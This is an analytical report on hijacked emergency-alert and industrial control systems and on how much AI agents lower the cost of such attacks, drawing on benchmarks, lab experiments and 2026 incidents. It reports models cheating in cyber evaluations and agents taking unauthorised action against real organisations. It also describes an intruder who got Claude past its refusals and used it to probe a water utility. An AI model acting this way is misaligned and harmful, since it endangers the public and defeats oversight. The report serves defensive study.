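In the United States, radio and television stations carry official warnings through the Emergency Alert System. In November 2025 the communications regulator, the FCC, warned that intruders had been taking over stations' audio. Its notice, quoted in MeriTalk's *FCC Urges Action After Obscene Material Airs in Hack*, describes real or simulated alert tones mixed with obscene language. The affected stations included one near Houston and another in Charles City, Virginia (Venta, 2025, in *FCC Report 11/30*). The Houston station restored its programmes within the hour, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack*.

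The intruders got in mostly through weak passwords. A station sends its programme from the studio to the transmitter over a link that often runs across the internet. Avett and Sharbaugh (2025), in *FCC Alerts Broadcasters of Cybersecurity Threat*, explain that the intruders reached the audio equipment on that link and reconfigured it to play their own sound. SBE Chapter 36's *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2025), a notice from a local society of broadcast engineers, says the targets were directly reachable from the internet and had short passwords. Intruders had also attacked alert units that still had simple or factory-default passwords. Investigators in the Houston case blamed a vulnerability in backup equipment, so passwords may not explain every case.

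Missing authentication could still make such a hijacking worse. Stations relay one another's alerts automatically when their equipment detects the right tones, and the tones do not authenticate the sender. An intruder at one station might therefore set off alerts even at stations with secure passwords.

In June 2026 the FCC adopted its first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the Emergency Alert System (EAS) (Coats, 2026, *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio*). The draft required stations to change default passwords, install security patches and add firewalls (Coats, 2026, *FCC Moves to Harden EAS Security After String of Radio Hacks*). These measures are well suited to the attacks of 2025, but they protect only the equipment, and the tones are still as easy to imitate as before. In September the FCC clarified that the password rule covered a narrower range of equipment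 than some broadcasters had assumed (Hormell, 2026, *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes*).

### Loss of public trust

A false siren disrupts a city's sleep for a night, but the more serious harm comes later if people ignore a real one. A siren works only if people believe it, whereas a train brakes when it receives radio-stop, whatever the driver thinks of the signal. Real alarms are also rare. If a town has one real emergency every five years, a single false alarm in that time means half the alarms were false.

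The German committee worried more broadly that such attacks damage people's confidence in the state's ability to function. It recommended communicating openly about incidents, including successful defences and quick repairs. Neither Dallas nor the German cities appear to have published measurements of whether residents responded less to later alarms, so the size of the lasting harm is unknown.

When Dallas had to switch off its sirens during tornado season, residents immediately lost that protection and had to rely on other alerts until technicians could restore the sirens. Ukraine had a more dangerous version of the same problem on 1 November 2026, when its air-raid app sent false warnings of radiation, chemical attack and a nuclear strike. *In the Russia-Ukraine war, nothing Is sacred* (Averre, 2026) cites a monitoring service that counted 122 false alerts in seven minutes. The air force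 told people to disregard the messages, and the developers temporarily suspended the app, which more than 6.6 million people rely on every day.

Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* that intruders had apparently compromised the app itself rather than forged a radio command. Other warning services automatically copied the false alerts, and some loudspeakers in the Lviv region announced a radiation emergency. Anyone there who doubted the phone alert and listened for a second source would have heard it confirmed over a loudspeaker.

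## What tests show about AI agents and industrial systems

To abuse an unauthenticated channel, an attacker still has to learn how its messages work and how they affect the equipment. Since 2025, researchers have been testing how much of that work an AI agent can do. Their tests involve computer networks, controllers and substation devices, so the results do not apply directly to the radio links of trains, aircraft and sirens.

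Each test covers only part of an attack. In a full attack, an agent may have to understand the equipment, get a device to accept commands, and keep the process in a harmful state. At a well-protected plant, it must first get through the office network. Researchers usually give the agent whatever parts of the attack they are not testing, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the starting conditions.

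### Understanding industrial files and traffic

In October 2025 Dragos ran a 48-hour industrial security contest in which more than 1,000 teams tried to solve 34 puzzles by analysing event logs, recorded network traffic and malware from industrial settings. An AI agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics solved 32 of the puzzles and finished sixth, according to its makers' paper, *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025). The agent led the contest for about an hour on the first day and stopped playing after 24 hours.

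The company calculates that its agent reached 10,000 points 37 per cent faster than the average of the top five human teams. This makes the agent's lead look larger than it was, because one slow team skews the average. The agent and the fastest human team both took about five and a half hours, with the agent finishing ten minutes earlier. People also helped the agent by fetching the puzzles, submitting the answers and giving it small hints, and it used every hint the organisers offered.

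Sixth place is still impressive, and suggests that by late 2025 agents already had much of the knowledge that used to make industrial specialists scarce. But the puzzles consisted of files and recordings, which, unlike running equipment, do not change when someone makes a mistake.

### Sending commands to a substation

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested AI agents on 81 tasks about digital substations, where protective relays and circuit breakers communicate over a computer network. Sixty tasks involved configuration files or recorded traffic. In the other 21, the agent interacted with a live, emulated device, for example by reading its data, changing a protection setting or opening a breaker. The agent already had the device's address and did not have to break in.

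The strongest of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 95.7 per cent of the tasks on configuration files and 85.0 per cent on recorded traffic, but only 60.1 per cent of the live tasks. Every model did better on the live tasks after the researchers gave the agents software tools designed for substation protocols.

| Model | Live tasks solved without special tools | With special tools |
|---|---|---|
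| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

Keppler and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to manipulate live systems without specialised tools. With these tools, GPT-5.1 solved almost every task, and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), did much better than GPT-5.1 had done without them. Such tools are hard to write but easy to copy, as is the software that lets a cheap radio imitate a specialised transmitter. A typical GPT-5.1 run took 25 seconds and cost three cents.

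Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had a similar experience in the summer of 2025. Its experts built tools for Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model from Anthropic, and had it re-create attacks on a realistic model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives PNNL's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. When one of the tools failed, Claude found another known technique that did the same job.

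The three-hour figure is PNNL's own estimate, not the result of a timed contest against people, and it presumably excludes the time the experts spent building the tools. The laboratory wanted the speed for defence, because a plant owner who can repeat an attack quickly can check whether each new protection works.

CritBench emulated its devices, so a successful command changed a value in software and no real breaker moved. The emulation also left out the peculiarities of different manufacturers' relays. An accepted command may have no physical effect, as with the pump in the tank example.

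### Keeping a process in a dangerous state

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed *PLCBench* to measure that last step. They connected four real controllers, made by Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulations of four processes: a single tank, a heating process, a heated mixing tank and a set of four linked tanks. The simulations sent sensor readings to the controllers and responded to their outputs, as a plant would.

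The agent started with network access to the controller, the controller's address, a description of the process, some live readings and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank more than 85 per cent full. It was not told which protocol the controller used, which locations in the controller's memory mattered, or what the controller's program did. It had an hour and 100 actions, and it succeeded if it held the process in the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds.

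Before the test, the researchers confirmed that each goal was achievable and that the process did not drift into the harmful state by itself. They scored the runs from records of the network traffic and the simulated process, and ignored the agents' own accounts. This was a sensible precaution, given that AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities.

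#### Where the runs stopped

Five models each tried every combination of controller and process three times, which makes 240 runs.

| How far the agent got | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never read a valid value from the controller | 98 | 40.8% |
| Read a value, but never wrote to one that the process used | 5 | 2.1% |
| Wrote to such a value, but did not disturb the process for 5 seconds | 22 | 9.2% |
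| Disturbed the process, but did not hold the goal for 30 seconds | 40 | 16.7% |
| Held the goal for 30 seconds | 75 | 31.3% |

Most of the failed runs, 98 in all, failed at the start, and 96 of those involved two of the four controllers. On one, every agent found the right service but few managed to communicate with it, while on the other, most never found the service. On the remaining two controllers, agents read a valid value in 118 of 120 runs.

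The test cannot show what made those two controllers difficult, because each protocol appeared on only one device. Zhou and colleagues warn owners not to treat an unfamiliar protocol as protection. They also ran the four processes on a software controller that used one common protocol. All 60 of those runs wrote to a value the process used, and half reached the goal.

Agents that could read from a controller could almost always write to it as well, because the controllers did not check who sent a command. Of the 142 runs that read a valid value, 141 also wrote one, and 137 wrote to a value that the process used. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable, so these results apply to unprotected controllers and don't show how common such controllers are.

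The physical process was a bigger obstacle. Of the 137 runs in which the agent wrote to a value the process used, 75 (about 55 per cent) succeeded. The rate was 74 per cent for the single tank but only 33 per cent for the four linked tanks, where the agent had to overfill one tank while keeping another about half full. Plants with many interacting parts might be harder still. But a saboteur may not need such precise control. Agents disturbed the process for at least five seconds in 115 runs, nearly half of all runs, and at some plants a short disturbance could stop production.

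#### What better feedback adds

In another comparison, the agents received more information about the process, including intermediate measurements and the state of the control loops. The comparison covered the two easier controllers and the three harder processes, with 90 runs using the extra information and 90 without it. Among runs in which the agent wrote to a value the process used, the success rate rose from 44.2 per cent (38 of 86) without the extra information to 64.0 per cent (57 of 89) with it. The 44.2 per cent is lower than the main test's 55 per cent partly because this comparison left out the single tank, the easiest process.

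The extra information helped agents see what their changes were doing and correct them. It did not affect whether they could communicate with the controller, since they had already managed that in every run. An intruder who can see the operators' screens may have much the same information, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that access to detailed monitoring data should not automatically include permission to change anything.

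#### How much depends on the model

The overall success rate of 31.3 per cent combines one very capable model with four weaker ones.

| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, out of 16 | Combinations with three successes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
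| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

In 40 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote to a value that the process used, and it succeeded in 38 of them (95 per cent). The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 97 such runs (38 per cent). The physical process was therefore hardly an obstacle for GPT-5.5, the best model. Eight of its ten failures came earlier, when it could not communicate with one of the two difficult controllers. Its successful runs typically took 38 actions.

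GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in all 16 combinations but on all three tries in only nine, so it was less consistent than its total suggests. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, but the first try matters much more if a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

The weaker models' scores may partly reflect their safeguards, because the researchers counted refusals to take part as failures. The scores also predate the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which did far better than the company's earlier models in AISI's tests of attacks on corporate networks.

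Open-weight models matter here because their users can remove the safeguards. In 2026 AISI found that two of them, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-5.5 dates from the spring of 2026, so an open-weight model would match it by about the end of the year if the delay stayed the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro's five successes in 48 runs suggest the delay may be longer for industrial tasks.

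#### How realistic the test was

Holding a tank at 85 per cent for half a minute would not cause a flood. In the hypothetical tank, a float switch at 4.5 metres out of 6 would have cut the pump's power at 75 per cent, before the agent reached its goal. The protection in PLCBench's own tank did not force the level down until it reached 90 per cent, so an agent could hold it at 85 per cent without triggering the protection. Zhou and colleagues recommend safety devices that do not depend on values an intruder can change. They did not test these or any other defences or study damage to equipment, and no operator was present to notice the readings and step in.

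The rules also placed limits on the agents that a criminal would not face. Agents could change values but could not replace the controller's program. The attackers who targeted American water and energy companies in the spring of 2026 did replace controllers' programs. The researchers limited how quickly the agents could send requests, too.

The researchers gave the agent network access, so the result is less applicable to plants that keep their controllers on a separate network, where getting access may be most of an attacker's work. But thousands of controllers are reachable from the internet, and an attacker who picks one of those starts with much the same access as the agent. The agent's bigger advantage over such an attacker was information. It had a description of the process and independent readings, which a stranger who comes across an exposed controller would lack, and the feedback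 experiment suggests that this would lower the success rate.

### Getting through the office network

AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks built for testing attack and defence, to test the earlier part of an attack. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The agent starts with access to one part of the network and has to reach the industrial equipment.

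No model had completed the Cooling Tower test by April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computers that came before the industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore cautions against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 failed at the same kind of step.

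In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. It does show that the updated model could complete the whole route, which the earlier version had failed to do a few weeks before.

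GPT-5.5 was tested in both Cooling Tower and PLCBench. In Cooling Tower, it could not get past the office computers. It succeeded in 79 per cent of its runs in PLCBench, where it started with direct access to the controller. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that in early 2026 a separate network protected a plant from an AI agent much better than the controller itself did.

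That protection has since weakened. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the institute's first corporate range, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

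Zero Energy simulates a corporate network, so it is only indirect evidence about industrial plants. But earlier models had failed to get past the ordinary computers in Cooling Tower, and models that can get through a harder corporate network would probably do better there too.

Thesis9 also lists reasons for caution about Zero Energy. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, which someone using the public version would have to get around. A mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No security team was watching the network. The same was true of AISI's earlier ranges, where setting off alerts carried no penalty for an agent.

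Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The targets were general computer systems, and many industrial sites are far from fully hardened, but this result supports putting a well-defended gateway in front of equipment that cannot defend itself.

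### Exploiting a flaw in a controller

An attacker can also exploit a software flaw in a controller, which is harder than using its normal commands but may give more control over the device. In September 2026 Forescout described an experiment with this kind of attack. Its researchers already had a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, for one controller, and they tested whether AI could adapt it to a similar controller with the same flaw.

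The researchers gave Claude the original exploit, a copy of the second controller's software and access to the device itself. The attempt worked, and the controller ran the researchers' code without requiring a password. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. The full cost was higher because that figure excludes the earlier stages and the researchers' time.

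Claude needed constant help from a researcher, who steered it away from false leads and irrelevant parts of the software and supplied technical details it could not work out alone. One early session produced an exploit that did not work. Partway through, the team also switched to a stronger version of Claude. Forescout concedes that one could argue the same researcher would have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI saved effort, but it does show that a model can contribute to this kind of work.

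The team then tried to extend the exploit to operate the controller remotely, and one of Claude's attempts permanently ruined the device. This would be a failure for a spy who wants to stay hidden inside a plant, but an attacker who wanted to sabotage the plant might accept it.

Owners who use agents to test their own equipment also risk this kind of damage. Forescout considers an authorised agent taking the wrong action a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller. Agents do sometimes go beyond their instructions, however. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A plant's owner would want to run agent-led tests on spare equipment first.

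An experiment like this may soon cost less. Forescout used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while Mythos Preview completed 22. Most of the time in Forescout's experiment went on a single obstacle specific to the second controller. Once the researcher and Claude understood it, Claude produced two working versions of the exploit in 12 minutes. A third controller might have its own obstacle, so the time saved might not carry over.

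In PLCBench, GPT-5.5 usually pushed a process into a harmful state in less than an hour without human help, using commands that the controller accepted without authentication. In the Forescout experiment, researchers spent days getting a controller to run their code and had not yet tried to affect a physical process. The tasks and models differ, but an attacker who could use either method would choose the unauthenticated commands. Forescout likewise expects attackers to prefer easier methods for now.

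### What AI adds for less skilled people

Specialists set up all of these tests. They chose the target, supplied the tools and sometimes corrected the agent. Someone without their knowledge might get much less out of the same model.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research institute RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave AI tools to only half of the 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical experience. Participants attempted three chains of tasks that covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. None of the tasks involved industrial equipment.

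AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant.

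A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If half the participants were novices, the groups with and without AI would each have had about 39 of them. At a completion rate of around 50 per cent, groups that small would have to differ by about 22 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The 18-point gap may therefore reflect a real and fairly large benefit, or it may be largely due to chance.

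AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and enough motivation to keep going, but did not make them better at every later task. That kind of help could matter for an unauthenticated channel, because the attacker does not later have to defeat a password or a message authentication code. Someone who has learned what a controller is and how to contact it may already know most of what an attack requires. The trial did not test this, so it is a guess.

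Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those, or about one in five of all participants with AI, needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. Many of the people who were refused did eventually get what they wanted.

The models in the trial, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now well behind the best. The participants also had to do much of the work themselves, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest range without human help. If an agent can carry out an entire attack, its user's skill may matter much less than it did in 2025. Neither PLCBench nor RAND's trial tested this directly, which would require giving novices a current agent and an industrial target without a specialist to prepare the tools.

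## AI in real attacks, and which costs it lowers

Specialists chose the targets and prepared the tools for those tests. Real attackers don't have that help, and two cases from 2026 give some idea of how AI helps them. In Mexico, an intruder guided by an AI model reached the edge of a water utility's control systems but could not get in. In the United States, five agencies warned that unknown attackers were using AI-written scripts against industrial controllers, but reported no damage.

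### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder stole data from Mexican government bodies with the help of two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Researchers at the Israeli company Gambit Security discovered the campaign because the attacker had left records of it, including long conversations with Claude, where outsiders could find them. They asked Dragos to examine the attack on the utility, and Dragos published its findings in May in *AI in the Breach*.

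The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it, without mentioning industrial equipment. Within hours, Claude picked out a server that linked the office network to the control systems. It rated the server a high-value target and recommended it as a priority, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. The server's login page asked only for a password. Claude tried many likely passwords, but none worked, and the intruder went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached any control system.

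A single password stopped the attack at the gateway. If the gateway had accepted anyone who connected, as many older controllers do, finding it would have been most of the intruder's work. Nobody has published which systems the gateway gave access to, so it is unclear whether the intruder could have affected the water supply.

The evidence of what the AI did is unusually good. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, mostly scripts written by AI. For the whole campaign, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands run by the AI, or about five commands per prompt. By contrast, Anthropic published no technical traces when it disclosed a suspected Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, and independent researchers disputed its account. In the Mexican case, Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned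 the accounts involved.

The list of victims is less certain. Gambit counted nine government agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations plus the utility. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the state of Jalisco denied a breach, the national electoral institute had not found one, and the utility did not immediately comment. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's requests, but Gambit and Dragos both describe the attacker using GPT models for part of the work. OpenAI may have meant only the attempts it had detected.

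Claude's effect is also hard to estimate. Dragos believes an intruder working by hand would have taken considerably longer to find the gateway. That is plausible, but nobody timed a person on the same network. The intruder was probably not a beginner, since Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the attackers broke into several of the victims manually.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

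On 19 August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency published a joint advisory, AA26-231A. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that attackers are using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring software, against poorly protected Siemens controllers in the United States. The sectors the attackers target most include energy, water, chemicals and manufacturing.

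The agencies judged that the attackers were doing reconnaissance and developing their capabilities, by testing tools on particular controller models and learning about particular sites so that they could disrupt those sites later. The scripts can read and write a controller's memory. The agencies list write operations among the attackers' actions but do not report that any equipment malfunctioned as a result.

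The advisory leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check it. It does not name the attackers, count the victims, identify the AI model or include a sample script. It also doesn't explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts, which is difficult to establish from code alone. At Monterrey, by contrast, investigators had the conversations in which Claude wrote the code. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that several agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, neither of which replied in time. The agencies may be protecting their sources, which would be reasonable, but readers have to take the central claim on trust.

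Some coverage tied the scripts to the July attacks on American water utilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) says those attacks were likely linked to the government's earlier warnings about Iranian hackers. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) says the targeted device had played a key role in the water attacks. The connection between the scripts and the attacks is doubtful, because the FBI had seen the July lock-outs only on two families of Rockwell controllers, and no public account appears to report that the July attackers used AI.

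### Other cases in 2026

In August Gambit described three more attackers who had used AI. One, a suspected ransomware operator, used Anthropic's coding agent in intrusions into six organisations in late June. The victims included an Australian energy utility, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. As the title suggests, the attackers wanted business information. The case adds to the evidence that AI helps intruders in office networks, but adds little about control equipment.

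The Telegraph reported the same month that Iranian-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown. The shutdown did not affect the national power supply. Sabin's account of the case doesn't mention AI, and the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown.

No further AI-assisted attacks on industrial equipment appear to have become public between September and early December 2026, although researchers published new tests. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no such attacks took place. Dragos's report came four months after the break-in at Monterrey, and investigators learned of that attack only because the attacker was careless with the records.

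### An attack's costs, stage by stage

AI can make some stages of an attack much easier without affecting others. The split between these stages is different for radio channels, where the attacker has to transmit from near the receiver.

| Stage | Controllers on a network | Radio channels |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the channel exists | Lower inside an office network, already very low on the internet | Already very low for the well-known channels |
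| Understanding it | Lower | Probably lower, but evidence is missing |
| Writing a tool | Lower | Probably lower, but evidence is missing |
| Reaching the receiver | Lower in tests, but the attempt at Monterrey failed | Unchanged |
| Causing a lasting effect | Lower in tests, no evidence from attacks | Evidence is missing |
| Avoiding arrest | Unclear | Unchanged |

#### Learning that the channel exists

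Public indexes list thousands of exposed controllers, and the attackers in the August advisory used such indexes to find their targets. AI can save little time in that search. It can help more inside an office network, where one server among hundreds may lead to the control systems and an intruder may not recognise it. At Monterrey, Claude identified such a server for an intruder who had shown no knowledge of industrial systems.

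The best-known radio channels are not hidden in this way, since people have discussed both radio-stop and the end-of-train flaw in public for years.

#### Understanding how it works

Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals to target it successfully. Language models have already been trained on many such manuals and can explain an unfamiliar one in minutes.

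In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a test of this kind of knowledge. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that ten models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps towards a given goal. Across 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, while three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded 17.9 to 31.9 per cent of the time. The best non-American open-weight model succeeded 36.2 per cent of the time, and the best American one 5.2 per cent.

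Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. It also sells security testing to industrial companies, so it benefits from alarming results. A plan can look correct and still fail on real equipment, as many runs in PLCBench did after the agent had sent valid commands. However, Frenos gave the models only a simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one would have raised their scores.

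There is much less public evidence for radio. Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise types of radio signal and tested language models on questions about telecommunications standards, but this work does not measure how much a model would help someone forge a command. Models would probably help at least a little, since much of the work of forging a command is reading documents and writing software.

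#### Writing a tool

The Monterrey records contain the best evidence for this stage. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program that the intruder used throughout the compromised networks, and kept correcting it when something failed. A second program, for controlling compromised computers, went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of development to hours. It also found that the techniques were all publicly known.

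The scripts in the August advisory had an even easier starting point, because the AI built them on freely available software that already handled communication with Siemens controllers. The hardest part of the attackers' work was already done before AI was involved. The people who attacked American controllers in the spring of 2026 needed only the manufacturers' software.

Neil Smith, who found the end-of-train flaw in 2012, thinks the same applies to trains. He told 404 Media, in *Hackers Can Remotely Trigger the Brakes on American Trains*, that everything needed was already on the internet and that "AI could even build it for you." This is an informed opinion, not a demonstration. If he is right, AI would mostly help people who want to attack a train but cannot write software, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

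#### Reaching the receiver

Attackers can already reach an exposed controller, so AI saves them no effort there. For controllers behind other defences, laboratory tests suggest that the effort needed is falling quickly. In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported on AI agents in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. In one, they started from a compromised device at the edge of the network and reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

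The same agents might not have got into the Monterrey gateway, since a laboratory is only as hard to enter as its builders make it. But the Monterrey intruder used models from before February 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since, so that failed attempt is a poor guide to what an intruder could do now.

A better AI model cannot make a radio signal travel further. Smith points out that nobody could stop an American train over the internet from another country, because the signal has to reach the train. CIRCL's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol Weak Authentication* (2025) reproduces CISA's record of the flaw, which lists attacks as not automatable. In CISA's rating scheme, this means that attackers cannot reliably automate all the steps from finding a target to exploiting it. CISA doesn't give its reasons, but the need to be within range is probably one.

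CISA made that assessment in July 2025, before today's models existed, but the limit is physical and should still hold. CISA knew of no exploitation, but a separate company's feed on the same page lists the flaw as exploited, with 70 per cent confidence, citing only an unspecified public report. The entry dates from 16 July 2025, less than a week after CISA's advisory, and may just reflect the news coverage.

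Limited radio range protects a receiver only from transmitters other than the operator's own. If an intruder took over the computers behind EFR's grid commands, for example, that would be a network attack, and AI could reduce the effort it takes, as it could for attacks on other networks.

#### Causing a lasting effect

In tests, the best AI models can now manipulate industrial processes fairly often. GPT-5.5 held most of PLCBench's simulated processes in a harmful state. Booz Allen's agents moved physical equipment within minutes, though that is still some way from causing lasting damage.

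No public case shows AI helping an attacker to cause a physical effect on industrial equipment. The attempt at Monterrey failed before that stage, and the August advisory describes preparation. Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, told Greig that this preparation was the first half of an attack and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done." That is probably true of a controller with no independent protection, but it is less true of a plant with float switches and alert staff.

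AI also makes mistakes during attacks. SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* (2026), which summarises Gambit's August findings, mentions accidental network outages after automated changes to settings. An outage is a nuisance in an office, but industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so an intruder who only wanted to look around or steal files might stop a process by accident.

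The receiver's design determines the effect of most radio commands. A train that receives a radio-stop signal brakes whether or not the sender used AI. Prolonged deception, such as keeping a false aircraft believable for hours, might require more skill, but there is no public evidence on whether AI would provide that skill.

#### Avoiding arrest

AI can help an intruder stay unnoticed. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. But using a commercial model creates a record of the attack. Gambit could reconstruct the Mexican campaign in detail because the attacker had kept the conversations. Model providers can also examine their own logs and ban accounts.

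Claude also objected to some of the attacker's requests and called instructions to delete logs and hide history "red flags". The attacker changed approach and eventually got past the refusals. Police still have not publicly identified anyone, and the only published clue is that the attacker consistently used Spanish. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids both the refusals and the AI company's logs.

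Radio attackers face a different risk, because the authorities can look for the source of a transmission. AI-written software would not have hidden the men the authorities traced in Wrocław and Taiwan.

### Whether AI cuts the skill required

The August advisory says AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools for attacking industrial systems. This claim is only about building tools, and the part about time is well supported. Dragos estimated that AI cut this work from days or weeks to hours in a real attack, and PNNL's researchers estimated a similar saving when they re-created attacks on a model water plant. Both are specialists' estimates made without a comparison group, but a saving that large is probably real.

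There is less evidence for the claim about expertise. RAND's trial, which used models that are now out of date, found little measurable effect on completion rates. The Monterrey intruder lacked industrial knowledge but evidently knew how to break into office networks. That case shows AI helping a skilled attacker move into a new field, but it doesn't show that AI can give a beginner all the skills needed.

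A stronger objection is that these channels were already easy to abuse. The people who stopped Polish trains in 2023, and those who entered controllers with default passwords, did not need AI. Making an attack easier has little practical effect when it already takes almost no effort. Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes the problem more urgent, but that the real lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems.

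The objection holds for the easiest targets, but not for equipment that was protected mostly by being unfamiliar, such as a controller with a rare protocol or a gateway that few intruders would recognise. Attackers had to spend considerable time working out how such equipment operates, and AI saves them that time. Diana Kelley of Noma Security similarly told Sabin that AI makes existing weaknesses easier to exploit. The agencies' word "dramatically" therefore fits these targets better than the easiest or the hardest ones. The hardest are protected by a good password or a message authentication code, and knowing how the equipment works does not get an attacker past either.

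### Who attacks, and how many targets they can handle

Dragos argues that AI mainly changes who attacks industrial systems. Far more people know how to break into office networks than know anything about industrial control. If AI identifies and explains the control systems, anyone who can break into an office network could threaten a water plant. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* also warns that AI expands the pool of capable attackers, but notes that the attacks are not yet autonomous or very sophisticated.

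Ari Ben Am, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need specialised industrial knowledge. This overstated what the Monterrey case showed, since the AI found the gateway but failed to enter it. Later results from stronger models, such as GPT-5.5 in PLCBench, make his claim more plausible for controllers that an attacker can already reach.

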